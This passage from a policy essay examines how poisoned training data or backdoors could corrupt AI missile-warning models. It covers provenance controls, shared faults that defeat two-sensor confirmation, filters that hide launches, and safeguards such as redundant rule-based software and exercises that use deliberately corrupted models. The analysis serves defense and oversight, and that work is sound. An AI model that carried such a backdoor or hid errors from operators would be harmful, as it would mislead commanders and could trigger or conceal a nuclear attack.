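The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit set provenance requirements when it sought AI software for missile threats in September 2026. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports, and displays the results within five seconds. Outputs must include "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". Vendors must also document their algorithms, models, training and test data, and "generation procedures" so that the government can evaluate them.

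An operator might learn from output provenance that the software's alert came from a particular radar and satellite, but not that the model had learned to interpret those signals from a faulty simulator. The required documentation of training-data provenance might reveal this, if it were detailed enough.

DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data in a vendor's favor but does not require it. That preference makes sense for threats that nobody has observed, but it makes it more important to document how vendors generate the data. In the solicitation, DIU does not ask for signed simulator versions, recorded seeds or independent regeneration, though the government could still add these to the contract.

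Frequent retraining would make the records harder to maintain. DIU wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance in real time, and favors vendors that can automate retraining. It also wants the system to save its decision-support analysis for training models. If one version wrongly identified a missile, its mistake could become a training example for the next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, and developers could do the same with the system's saved analysis.

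### Cost, secrecy and old data

Computing hashes takes little processing power. At the solicitation's normal rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, the system would take in about 13 terabytes a year. An ordinary modern processor could hash data even at the maximum rate of about 5 gigabytes a minute. Having a second person label a large archive again would take much more effort, possibly years of work.

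Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposals would reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Developers of a warning model could begin by requiring a second person to approve the few changes that could do the most harm, such as new simulator settings and corrections to launch labels.

In the invented example, the laboratory may not want the contractors to see its simulator, especially if they compete with it. The contractors can still use hashes and signatures to check what they received without seeing how the laboratory made it. Regeneration requires someone outside the laboratory to run the simulator, but a government team could do this for the contractors. The Pentagon's test manual already calls for testers to seek contracts that give them access to developers' computing environments, datasets and models.

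The government team would need clearance for everything in the chain. A complete lineage record could reveal what American intelligence knows about a foreign missile, so agencies might restrict access to it. People investigating a suspicious model might then be unable to see where its data came from.

Provenance is hardest to establish for old recordings. If the Space Force signed a 1991 recording today, the signature would reveal later changes but not any made before the signing. Discarding every recording with an incomplete history would be the safest response to tampering, but could leave too few real launches to train or test a model.

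A compromise would be to sign the whole archive now and grade each recording by how well other evidence supports it. A recording of a launch that also appears in radar records or another country's announcement would get a high grade. The Space Force could reserve the best-supported recordings for testing, and train on the others only after checking whether they changed the model's answers on the test set. It would have to limit how often it ran this check to keep the test independent.

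## What would a corrupted model change in a warning decision?

If a corrupted model got past the provenance controls and into service, it could miss a real launch (a false negative) or report one that never happened (a false positive). The harm would depend on the model's job and on whether other sensors or people caught the error in time.

### Hiding an attack or inventing one

The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads explode. The Pentagon calls this "launch under attack" and expects several independent sensors to confirm the attack (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, SIPRI, 2025). If a false report passed this check, a president could start a nuclear war by mistake.

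If a corrupted model failed to report a real attack, leaders would have less time, or none, to launch their own missiles before the incoming ones landed. They could probably still retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive and the first explosions would reveal the attack. But they would lose minutes they could have used to get to safety and move bombers off their runways. A false report of an attack is arguably worse, since it could cause a nuclear war that nobody had chosen to start.

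Developers can usually reduce missed launches only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. They adjust the balance by changing the threshold score at which a model reports a missile, and a lower threshold means fewer missed launches. Changing the threshold may do little against a backdoor, which can make a model confident in the wrong answer.

Some countries have very little time to catch either error. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The United States would have longer to respond to missiles from Russia or China because those missiles would travel farther.

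### Filters, rankings and combined assessments

A filter decides which tracks the crew sees. At the rates Sodders gives for False Track Reduction, a filter that removed 80% of false tracks would discard about 5,200 tracks a month. If one of those were a real launch, a random review of 100 discarded tracks would have about a 2% chance of finding it. A false alarm is much easier to notice because it appears on the screen, and the crew can check it against data from other sensors.

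*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes automation bias as people's tendency to trust automated systems too much and ignore signs of trouble that the systems haven't flagged. If a model filters out tracks, the crew may not see any such signs unless they look at the discarded tracks or hear from a radar site.

A model that only ranks alerts can do less damage, because every track stays on the list. Crews see an average of about nine potential events an hour, so on an ordinary day they could probably check them all. A corrupted ranking might delay their response to a single launch during a busy period, but it couldn't hide hundreds of launches behind nine false tracks. It could also put a false track at the top, though the crew could still examine the data behind it.

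A corrupted model that combines satellite and radar data into one assessment could raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. It could also hide disagreement between the sensors, which is the best clue that something is wrong. If the satellites appear to show 200 missiles and the radars show none when they should be able to see them, an officer has good reason to doubt the attack. An officer who sees only a single figure, such as a 97% chance of an attack, can't tell that the sensors disagree. Displaying each sensor's own result beside the combined one would help.

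The United States already does some of this fusion without machine learning. It uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data from several command centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists. Participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, but they also concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high, real data are scarce and human oversight is difficult. A learned model that had to recognize a mass attack within minutes would meet all three conditions.

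### What if both sensors are wrong for the same reason?

Dual phenomenology makes false alarms rare if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each wrongly report an attack in 1% of ambiguous events. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same event is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty estimate of a foreign missile in both training sets. Each model is still wrong 1% of the time, but the chance of a double error is now:

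0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about one in 925

Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both raise one together in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose poisoning gives them a shared fault that triggers both in 0.1% of cases, while each model's overall error rate stays at 1%. Double false alarms become about 11 times as common, yet tests of either model alone would give the same error rate as before. When the infrared model raises a false alarm, the chance that the radar model will wrongly confirm it rises from 1% to about 11%.

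The table adds missed launches, assuming that each model misses 1% of them and that a tenth of those errors are shared.

| Outcome | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an attack that isn't happening | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| Both miss a real launch | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| At least one misses a real launch | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 53 |

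The last row matters because a rule that two sensors must agree protects much better against false alarms than against missed launches. Someone would have to fool both models to fake a confirmed attack, but would need to corrupt only one to prevent confirmation of a real attack. The crew would still have the other sensor's report and presumably investigate it, but they might lose time.

These error rates are invented. Average error rates also understate the danger of sabotage, because an attacker can make both models fail on the same event. If both models had a backdoor with the same trigger, and each backdoor worked on 90% of triggered events, both models would be wrong on at least 80% of those events.

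#### How sensors could lose their independence

The infrared and radar models could depend on the same intelligence estimates even if their simulators differ. They could also share labels. If developers label radar recordings from satellite reports, a false infrared label becomes a false radar label. Corruption could also reach both models through a contractor that works on both sensors, as SciTec does. If one model combines data from both sensors, there is no second model to check its output against.

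The physical difference between infrared and radar sensors still limits the damage. Corrupting an infrared model can't create a radar echo, and poisoned training data can't directly alter radar software that follows handwritten rules. In the 1979 false alarm, officers found the error by checking with the sensor sites. If only the infrared model were corrupted to miss a launch, the radars could still detect the missile later, so the main harm would be lost time.

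### How much can people catch?

A recent near miss shows both the value and the limits of human review. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because a flawed intelligence report, written with the help of AI, said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Keating adds that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

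People did stop the operation, but they had more time than a warning crew would have. The account, which relies on four anonymous sources, also leaves it unclear how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

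In February 2026, a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system, and that it is still unclear what role the Maven Smart System played. Its maker, Palantir, later changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The suspected fault was in the system's input data, not its training data, but a person reading a confident recommendation might not be able to tell which was at fault.

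Too little trust is also dangerous. If a model raised false alarms every week, its crew could learn to dismiss a real warning. Someone who wanted to hide an attack might therefore try to discredit the model instead of making it miss launches. However, frequent errors would give the developers a reason to investigate.

### Who is worried about what?

Most official commitments are about who decides to launch. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A corrupted warning model wouldn't violate that agreement, because a person would still make the decision, but would base it on false information. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most serious risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe, rather than from giving it authority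 over the weapons.

US Strategic Command has been more optimistic. General Cotton, its former head, wanted AI at the center of modernization, with humans keeping the final decision. He also called for research into cascading effects and unexpected behavior in AI models. His successor, Admiral Correll, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI to gain an advantage in decision-making, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Correll also said the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. That could include training data, but he was speaking about the information environment in general.

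The strongest argument for AI in warning systems concerns false alarms. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects AI to help operators rule out false alarms, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and recognize faulty sensors. This would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the collection of signatures. Agahi worries mainly about inaccurate assessments and excessive reliance on them, rather than poisoned training data.

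Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear risk, is much more cautious. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, opposes using AI in critical nuclear command functions and warns that data poisoning could make a military system miss targets or mistake friendly forces for enemies. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, discusses cyber threats more generally and accepts that AI could be beneficial in narrow roles with backup systems and oversight, provided its failure could never be catastrophic.

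Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data, including data corrupted deliberately in a cyber operation, could skew the output of decision-support systems. A report from the Federation of American Scientists describes both data poisoning and hidden triggers, and participants in the federation's workshop thought the risk of poisoning was still high. Neither report estimates how likely such corruption is in a warning model.

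The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* focuses on the wider effects of AI. It warns that AI is spreading through nuclear operations faster than governments understand the risks, and that human control means little if leaders must rely on AI to keep up. The organization, which works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic risks, wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind.

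There may still be time to do this before AI becomes deeply embedded. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The Federation of American Scientists found that much of the American command system is too old to adopt AI quickly. The Federation recommends first checking whether simpler upgrades or changes in doctrine could bring the same benefits at lower risk.

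### Designing the system to survive a bad model

Saltini recommends running redundant systems alongside AI and keeping the ability to return to manual control. For missile warning, the older rule-based software could keep processing the same sensor data as the new model. Poisoned training data wouldn't directly affect the older software's rules, although someone could still tamper with its code or thresholds.

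It is hard to decide what to do when the old software and the new model disagree. If the crew has to examine every track that the old software flags as suspicious, the new model saves them no work. As a compromise, the model could remove isolated tracks, but the crew would see everything when many tracks appear at once. At about nine potential events an hour, a threshold of 50 within ten minutes should rarely interrupt normal work. This rule would make a large attack much harder to hide, but a corrupted model could still hide a single missile.

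Manual control also has limits. A crew has no reason to switch to it if the model filters out a launch and everything else looks normal. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people can lose skills when they rely on automation, so crews would need regular practice without the model.

Developers could also use several models of different designs. This protects against some programming errors but not necessarily against poisoned data, since Salmi and Bogucka's radio backdoor worked about equally well on three types of model. The models therefore also need training data from independent sources.

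Fail-safe reviews could check whether those sources are independent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic assessments of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. It warns that some assumptions behind past reviews may no longer hold, including that testing can adequately validate the technology.

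Reviewers of a warning system could trace every dataset and every estimate that the infrared and radar models share. They could also, without telling the crew, replace one model with a deliberately corrupted copy during an exercise on equipment isolated from the live network. The copy would hide a launch in some runs and report a false one in others. The reviewers could then measure how often the crew noticed each error and whether they did so before a leader would have had to decide.
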